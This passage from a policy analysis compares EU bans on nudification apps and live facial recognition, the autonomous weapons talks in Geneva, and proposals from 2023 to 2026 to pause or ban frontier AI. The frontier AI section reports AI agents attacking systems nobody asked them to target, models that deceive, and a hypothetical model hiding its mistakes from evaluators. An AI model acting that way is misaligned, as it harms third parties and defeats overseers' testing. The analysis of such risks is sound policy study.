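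Opposition to the ban is difficult to measure because both of Parliament's votes covered the whole Omnibus. Parliament approved its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* records 174 abstentions. An MEP who wanted the ban but opposed delaying the high-risk duties could not express both views in the final vote. Heise's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reports resistance to other parts of the package, such as moving the rules for medical devices and toys into separate laws.

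The main dispute about the ban was over its scope. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support a ban but do not want it to cover every system that someone could misuse. They argue that no developer can guarantee that users will never get around its safeguards, and that developers who release their models openly have less control over how others use them. They propose banning only systems without adequate safeguards.

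The final text is close to that proposal. It forbids companies to market a system designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For those generators, the prohibition works as conditional permission, because a developer can keep its product on the market by filtering requests, training the model to refuse and correcting reported misuse.

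The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden images, and the Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore normally face criminal law, if anything, and not the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so legislators were targeting the technology.

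The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that officials have also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the finding shows that obvious violations can continue after a ban takes effect.

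### Why the two bans differ

The most obvious difference is who would lose from each ban. National governments vote in the Council and control the police who want live facial recognition, whereas no government depends on nudification apps. This fits the Council's decisions to widen the police exceptions in 2022 and to add the nudification ban itself in 2026. But governments did accept some limits on their own power, including the ban on predicting crimes from personality alone. If they had only protected themselves, one would also expect the final Act to restrict shops more than police. Instead, it bans live identification by police and leaves shops mainly to data protection law, perhaps because that law already forbids most such use by shops.

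A woman whose photograph an app has altered to show her naked can describe what happened to her, whereas the harm from live facial recognition is spread thinly over everyone who passes a camera. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led work on the Omnibus, stressed that such apps affect "real people, overwhelmingly women". In the EU's debate over facial recognition, as in Britain's, sympathy for identifiable victims, such as missing children, increased support for the technology and became a reason for exceptions.

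The Grok scandal best explains the timing. The apps had existed for years, and the Act's negotiators had left them legal, but within three months of the scandal both the Council and Parliament supported a ban. Besides drawing attention to the abuse, Grok had made it far more common.

A scandal involving a state may have less effect. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and identify participants with facial recognition. Digital rights groups argued that the law violated the AI Act, and newspapers across Europe covered it, but the Omnibus left the rules on live identification unchanged. Legislators may have thought the existing ban already covered the case, so the lack of change doesn't prove that they treat states more leniently.

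The number of lawful uses seems to explain how legislators worded the bans. An app designed to undress people without their consent has practically no lawful use, so they could forbid it outright. Image generators have many lawful uses, and legislators allowed them with safeguards. Live facial recognition can find a kidnapped child as well as track a protester, and legislators banned it with exceptions. The pattern appears within the nudification ban as well as between the two bans, so it is more convincing than an explanation based only on comparing the two. But two main cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. A scandal about a useful product, or about a useless one that governments wanted, would be a better test.

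### Whether a short list makes other uses look acceptable

Some critics argue that a list of bans legitimises everything it leaves out. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, Ella Jakubowska of the campaign group EDRi said the Act took steps towards legalising live facial recognition across the EU. On this view, police forces that had never used the technology now have a list of approved purposes. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 that the Act could stop member states from passing stricter laws of their own, because it is meant to create a single set of rules for the European market.

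Defenders can reply that the Act does not make anything lawful. It states that the high-risk label does not mean a use is legal under other laws, and data protection law still applies. Before 2025, police in some countries could use live identification under general rules on personal data, so a ban with exceptions restricted them further. The final Act also lets member states refuse the exceptions or set stricter rules for biometric identification, which partly addresses the concern about national laws.

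The nudification case partly supports the defenders. When the Commission confirmed that the list did not cover such apps, MEPs sought to fill the gap rather than accept the apps. But they did so after a scandal, and without one, a broad reading of the existing bans might be the only way to address a new harm. ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines* calls for such a reading because the bans are supposed to prevent harm. The Commission's answer on nudification shows the limits of that approach, since no reasonable interpretation of the old list would have covered the apps.

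The critics have a stronger case on uses just outside the list. Legislators justified leaving these uses off the list by attaching conditions to them. Searches of recorded footage with facial recognition, for example, are in the high-risk tier, but the Omnibus postponed the duties for that tier from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, police can carry out these searches without the approval and other safeguards that the AI Act will require, though data protection law and national rules still limit them.

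Researchers could test whether the list also leads more countries to adopt the uses it permits by counting those that had no live facial recognition before 2025 and have since passed laws to allow it under the exceptions. If many have, and cite the Act as their reason, the critics are probably right. If most have kept the complete ban, the list has restrained police more than it has encouraged them.

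## Autonomous weapons talks, 2012 to 2026

The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so its bans do not apply to autonomous weapons. Governments discuss these weapons mainly in Geneva. The debate began with a call for a ban and has moved towards setting conditions for their use.

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that it had been drafting since before the report came out. The directive permits such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some of them before development and again before use.

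### How campaigners took up the ban

Earlier warnings from scientists had little effect. A few roboticists and philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, but the large humanitarian organisations showed little interest.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied this period in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), a book about why advocacy groups take up some problems and ignore others that look equally serious. Carpenter questioned people who work on human security, mapped the links between their organisations and followed several campaigns seeking support, including the one against autonomous weapons. A few well-connected organisations acted as gatekeepers. Their decision to adopt a cause depended heavily on who was proposing it, who already worked on it and how well it fitted their other work, and less than one might expect on how serious the problem was.

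It was hard to win support for a campaign against autonomous weapons, partly because they sounded like science fiction. Human Rights Watch gave the cause credibility, since other groups tend to follow its lead on weapons, and in April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. If Carpenter is right, governments may never consider a ban because campaigners have already decided not to pursue it. But growing public attention to armed drones might have put the issue on the agenda even without Human Rights Watch.

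The coalition campaigned much as earlier ones had against landmines. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that this approach suits autonomous weapons badly. Anyone can recognise a landmine, but autonomy is a function that software can add to a drone, a tank or a ship's gun. Mines had also injured many people by the time campaigners sought a ban, while campaigners against autonomous weapons had no victims to point to in 2012.

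Campaigners against landmines also argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Rosert and Sauer think this argument is risky for autonomous weapons because better software could weaken it, as it weakened objections to facial recognition based on error rates. They would put more weight on human dignity, which might be violated when a machine decides to kill someone, no matter how accurate the machine is. They also suggest a duty to keep people in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

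The campaign had already begun to move this way. In 2019 it published its main elements for a treaty, which combined a general duty of human control with prohibitions on some systems and rules for others. On its website, which carries Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign now calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force", though it still petitions for a ban. Supporters of a ban therefore helped change the question, partly because they thought the new one would lead to a better treaty.

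### What counts as human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the British group Article 36, which proposed in 2013 that people should keep such control over individual attacks. The phrase suited supporters of a ban, because a treaty requiring meaningful control would forbid any weapon that made such control impossible. It also let governments discuss how much control is enough without mentioning a ban.

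The American phrase allows more than "meaningful control" does. US diplomats have said at the talks that the appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. Suppose a commander sends out a drone to find and destroy tanks in a 50-square-kilometre area over the next ten hours. This might count as appropriate judgment if the commander has checked that no civilian vehicles there resemble tanks. Someone who insists on meaningful control could object that the commander doesn't know what will be there nine hours later.

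At one earlier session, the United States and Russia objected to references to human control as a critical issue, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The chair later circulated a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that combines the rival phrases. The paper is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Even this compromise could support a ban, since one delegation at consultations in early 2026 wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for meaningful control or for the compromise version of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

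### The two-tier approach

Many governments now favour a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This "two-tier approach" resembles the EU's AI Act on a small scale. Supporters of such a treaty disagree about what to prohibit. The table compares three versions, the first from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

| Proposal | Prohibited | Regulated |
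|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Weapons with unpredictable effects, and any that target people | Other autonomous weapons, with limits on targets, area, duration and scale |
| France, Germany and other European states, 2022 | Weapons that operate completely outside human control and a chain of command | Other weapons with autonomous functions |
| The United States and six allies, 2023 | Weapons that armies could not use in line with the existing laws of war | Other autonomous weapons, through measures such as testing and training |

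The ICRC, the European states and the Americans would all allow a ship to shoot down incoming missiles automatically under some conditions. They differ over a drone that a commander sends to find and kill enemy soldiers in one square kilometre for half an hour. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people. The European states would probably allow it because a commander chose the place and time. The Americans would allow it if it could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

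Few armies want a weapon their commanders cannot control, and weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war are already illegal to use. A government can therefore support the two-tier approach without giving up anything it plans to buy. The approach includes prohibitions, but the number of governments that accept it is a poor guide to how many would support the ICRC's bans.

### Declarations on responsible use

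In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. At the summit, the United States also published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 governments later joined. They agreed that they should use military AI in line with international law, test it rigorously, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

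The declaration is not binding. It assumes that states will use AI, and it lists no weapons that they should refuse to build.

Support for a new treaty seems to have grown since 2023, which suggests that this framing has not displaced the idea. During a week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 supporters, just over half of the members of the weapons treaty under which the talks take place. Many governments have both supported a new treaty and signed a declaration on responsible use.

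The declarations have also lost support among the governments they were meant to suit. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and the United States and China did not. The text's principles were voluntary, so the military powers that declined to endorse them probably object to more than the word "ban".

### The review conference of November 2026

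The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to 2013, when members agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. In 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts.

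On 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, the group adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. Under the report, as described in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration as appropriate, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. The report also keeps people responsible for what the weapons do.

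The report presents these limits as ways to comply with existing law. It does not ban weapons that target people. In World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners called this a major omission. The ICRC complained that the report also left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, although the idea had wide support.

The group's mandate was due to end with the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Governments arrived with very different plans for what should follow.

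| | What the group would produce | When | Days of talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair (Peru) | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

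By the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a weaker commitment. If all 98 belonged to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its members.

The final document names no objectors. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Russia resisted most openly. On the first day it blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

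The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty. He reports that the text on the screen in the closed meeting grew steadily weaker. On Friday afternoon it provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states presumed would be a protocol. A later version kept the instrument but dropped the presumption.

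At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither.

Under the adopted mandate, the group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its nature in advance. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Because the group works by consensus, a single member can block that recommendation.

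Earlier mandates were vaguer. In 2021, the group's task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2022). In 2023, the task became to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). That mandate also left the nature of the instrument open, which a speaker in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called "a carefully crafted formula".

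The goal of the talks has therefore become more definite, moving from measures to elements to an instrument, but states have still not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

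Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol. But the old mandate was expiring, and the group's work would have ended if members had not agreed on a new one. Treaty supporters had more to lose from that than Russia did. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), tired negotiators insisted that the deal was better than nothing.

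### Framing, consensus and military interest

Framing alone can't explain why the conference did not agree to negotiate. Delegates spent a night arguing over the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so they were aware of the option. Russia had the words removed because it understood what they could lead to. This looks more like the open use of procedure that Bachrach and Baratz expected once a suppressed issue comes up for debate.

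Framing may have mattered earlier, when the experts decided what kind of text to write. If their job is to explain how existing law applies to a new weapon, a ban needs a special justification that advice on compliance does not. During the conference, the draft gained a heavily qualified passage under which the instrument would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The adopted mandate still has the group consider whether the law needs further development, so this framing narrows the task but does not rule out new rules.

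The consensus rule did more direct damage. It shaped the drafts as well as the final decision, because a chair has little reason to circulate a text that one delegation will certainly reject. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state can accept a passage for years and withdraw its agreement at the end. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* notes that in 2021 the group could not agree on a report for the previous review conference. Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia forced an annual meeting into informal mode by refusing to confirm the meeting's rules unless it restricted observers.

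The UN General Assembly discusses the same subject with many of the same governments, but decides by majority. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted on a resolution calling on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Three weeks later, the CCW meeting in Geneva could not agree to keep the word "negotiate". Opinion among governments hardly changed in those weeks, so the voting rule is the best explanation for the difference.

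The vote is less informative about framing. The resolution mentions "an instrument", which could be a ban, a two-tier treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments that disagree about these options could all vote for it. The vote shows that a large majority wanted to start negotiating, but not how many wanted to prohibit anything. Voting yes also carried little risk, since the resolution is not binding and governments could expect somebody else to block negotiations. To separate the effect of framing from that of the voting rule, the Assembly would have to vote on a text that prohibited a particular kind of weapon, such as one that targets people. If that text passed as easily, the consensus rule would seem to be the main reason for the cautious wording. If support fell sharply, it would show that governments had agreed on the vague wording while disagreeing about prohibition.

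Military interest explains why some states wanted to use their veto. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the weapons as already in use and spreading fast. One reason, seen in the war in Ukraine, is that each side jams the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can finish an attack without a link is much harder to stop. A government at war, or expecting to be, would give up more by accepting a ban now than it would have in 2012.

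But a state's interest in having these weapons does not fully explain its position either. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on them, in December 2023, and against the one in 2026, although it wanted the weapons in both years. Its vote probably changed both because the earlier resolution asked for little more than a report and because a new administration took a different view of international rules. Pakistan, which also has a large military, told the conference that its decision would make or break the treaty's credibility.

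The consensus rule best explains why this conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and military interest best explains why Russia and the United States resisted negotiations. Changing the rule would let the majority write a treaty without those two countries, but would not make them join it.

### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that nobody can define autonomous weapons well enough to ban them. Many existing systems, such as ship defences, pick targets automatically once a crew switches them on. A broad ban would make these illegal, while a narrow one might miss a drone that locks on to a target by itself in the last few seconds of flight.

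The September report weakens this objection. All 128 CCW members were able to accept a description of the weapons as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The description excludes systems for which a person decides the specific target and the timing of the attack. However, governments can agree on a description more easily when it has no legal consequences. If a treaty used it to define a ban, they would argue over whether a commander who approves "any tank in this valley" has chosen a specific target. The ICRC's version avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on what the weapon is meant to strike, which is often easier to establish than how autonomous the weapon is.

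Verification may be harder. A software update could let a drone attack without an operator's approval, and an inspector who looked at the drone would see no difference. States would also hesitate to show their targeting software to rivals. Supporters of a treaty can answer that armies could keep secure records of who approved each attack, which investigators could check after civilians were killed. Some existing bans, including the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, work without inspections. A secret violation would matter more with autonomous weapons, though, because a country that expected its enemy to cheat might lose a battle by complying.

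The United States makes a humanitarian argument too. In a paper for the review conference, reported by 日本時事新聞, it argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. For example, a missile that recognises its target could hit one vehicle where an older weapon would have destroyed the street. The United States also argued that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It prefers a non-binding document because governments could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

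Hitting a target precisely is different from choosing the right one. A weapon could hit exactly what its software selected and still kill a farmer whose tool looked like a rifle. The ICRC argues that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. A two-tier treaty could also keep many of the benefits, since it would let armies use precise weapons against vehicles and missiles within limits. Evidence could settle whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, though it would not resolve the objection from human dignity. Armies hold most of the data and have little reason to publish it.

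Another argument is that the most important countries need to join. The Japanese government said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons without any human involvement, but it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and wanted every country with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 spells out the concern that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. On this view, the consensus rule is useful because it prevents members from adopting rules that the most important countries will ignore.

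Supporters of a treaty reply that a rule that Russia and the United States would both accept today might forbid almost nothing. They could negotiate elsewhere, without a veto, and hope that a widely accepted ban would make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, warned in March that some countries might pursue such a breakaway treaty (Le Poidevin, Reuters). But some governments have given up a weapons ban after years under it because they thought they might need the weapon. Reuters also reported that several European countries have recently left the treaty against landmines because of threats from Russia.

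## Proposals to pause or ban frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons have a forum for negotiating, but no treaty covers frontier AI and no international body has the power to limit it. The best-known proposals to stop it therefore began as open letters. By late 2026, members of Congress had written a ban, a White House official had rejected a pause before the UN Security Council, and the head of a leading AI company wanted the whole industry to slow down.

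### The 2023 letter and the companies' answer

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on every leading developer to pause the training of powerful AI systems for six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies delayed. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter asked whether people should build such systems at all, and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

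The request in the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was mild, since companies could have kept selling their existing models and resumed training in the autumn. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company within months.

The companies responded by committing to pause only under certain conditions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, listed the safeguards each level needed, and promised to pause if safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would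 largely set themselves.

Under these scaling policies, each developer continues by default until its own tests show that it should stop, whereas the letter called for every developer to stop before anyone knew whether the next model was dangerous. A pause became one safeguard within a plan for continued development. The policies improved on the letter in one respect, by naming particular dangerous capabilities and what to do about them. The letter gave no way to tell before training whether a model would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

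Companies could also rewrite their promises. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained that such policies easily become too rigid, because lines that seem important in advance can look silly later. This is a fair concern with a fast-moving technology, but commercial pressure also gives developers a reason to dismiss their earlier limits as silly, and nobody outside Anthropic could make it keep to them.

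In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

The 2023 pause would have ended on its own, so its supporters would have had to argue for an extension. The prohibition proposed in 2025 has no end date, so anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have to argue for lifting it. Lifting it would also require public support, separately from safety. Even a company that proved its system safe would have to wait if most people did not want it. The prohibition would affect ordinary users less than the pause would have, because it would leave alone both the AI they already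 use and the next few models.

### Amodei's change of view

Amodei's 2026 essays show an influential person reconsidering a slowdown over several months. In January he wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI, data plus computing power, is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to stop them. He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was possible, in which export controls on chips would hold China back by a few years and the democracies could use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

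By June, Amodei wanted more from government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly in them. He proposed compulsory testing by outside experts for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft, which could call for harsher rules, but he did not want to go further than the evidence supported.

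In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Also, in a serious incident, another company's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

He still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. He writes that studying the models of that period to prevent later dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises, and he believes an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause for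 laboratory research, but a weaker one to the letter, which also called on developers and policymakers to use the time to set up regulators and agree on shared safety rules. Governments could have begun that work when only the 2023 models existed, and three years later Congress was still discussing which regulator to create.

Amodei reversed his view on slowing down AI development, but at the end of November he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

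Amodei's January objections were mostly about feasibility, and those obstacles had barely changed by September. The recipe for powerful AI was as simple as before, China was still competing, and no new body could enforce a limit. But he had come to see the danger as greater and nearer, and he then proposed ways around some of the obstacles, such as placing outside evaluators inside companies to check that they keep their commitments. This suggests that people who call an option infeasible may partly mean that it isn't worth the trouble. Amodei could reply that a frightening incident makes governments and rivals more willing to cooperate, which would actually make a limit more feasible.

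Amodei's account of his own reasons also deserves some caution, since his company would have to follow the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead. But self-interest alone does not explain the proposal well. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who are both trying to overtake Anthropic, also responded favourably. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would also have had the same motive in January.

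Pressure from employees may have mattered too. In July, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that gave Amodei's proposal its name. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time".

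ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the employees' statement as a request to slow AI down. The employees had asked only for the ability to slow it down later. Both people who wanted an immediate pause and people who hoped never to need one could sign, which probably helps explain why so many did. The story presented a pause as more popular inside the companies than the statement alone can show.

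### What "pacing" permits

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He defines it as making sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. The September plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
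2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments would have to help, because some kinds of agreement between competitors may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Suppose evaluators discover that a new model hides mistakes from the people testing it. Under pacing, the company delays the model to work on the problem while its other research continues. If the company solves the problem in three months, pacing and a conditional pause have much the same effect. They differ if the problem remains after three years. A supporter of the 2025 statement would say the company may not proceed. The September definition leaves this case open because it describes how long to take, but not what to do if no amount of time is enough.

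Amodei's November essay partly fills the gap by proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The government could block a company from training a model internally, as well as from releasing it, if either posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In June Amodei had proposed blocking only deployment. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

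Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, supports the waiting period but estimates that it would gain little time. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The table gives the median estimates, which Lifland stresses are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
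|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A rule that sounds strict can have little effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while the new one is delayed. Lifland also estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland would prefer longer waiting periods and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

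Pacing also leaves out the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence. Amodei addressed this directly in November, recalling that before he founded Anthropic he decided the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", because many organisations can build it and the size of the risk depends on their choices. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which would leave the decision to stop with the company. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, which is narrower than a say in whether companies create it.

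Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks this works for today's systems but that Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, companies' procedures could fail even if evaluators confirmed that every company had followed them. If Amodei is right, a ban would give up enormous benefits to prevent a disaster that careful engineering could have prevented. Much of the case for asking "how?" before "whether?" therefore depends on whether careful engineering can make the risks of superintelligence very small, a technical question that nobody has settled.

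### A ban in Congress and a race in the White House

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill that first addresses whether to build superintelligence. According to their summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written clear rules for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban or evaded the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution, and a person who did so could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

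The bill does not abolish AI, and Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that once the agency had written its rules, companies would file plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The bill therefore combines a ban, a moratorium and a licensing system. An agency friendly to the industry could end the moratorium quickly by writing weak rules, while a hostile or underfunded one could prolong it for years by writing none.

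The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than most, which require AI to outperform people at nearly everything. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including the overthrow of the US government. It also bans "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, helping to design biological weapons or modifying the system's own functions.

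Some models on sale in late 2026 might already be illegal under the bill's definition. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", and he assumes that current models can deceive. A company's lawyers would argue that its product falls short in enough areas to escape the definition. A supporter could defend the breadth of the definition, since a ban on only obvious superintelligence might take effect too late to be enforced. But that breadth makes it misleading to say the bill forbids only a distant, theoretical technology.

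Other groups want to go at least as far internationally. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicises an appeal to halt frontier AI worldwide. However, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

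President Trump defined the problem differently that week. He told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If AI is a race with a single winner, a pause means losing, so the right policies are those that keep American companies ahead. Safety measures are acceptable on this view as long as they don't slow anyone down.

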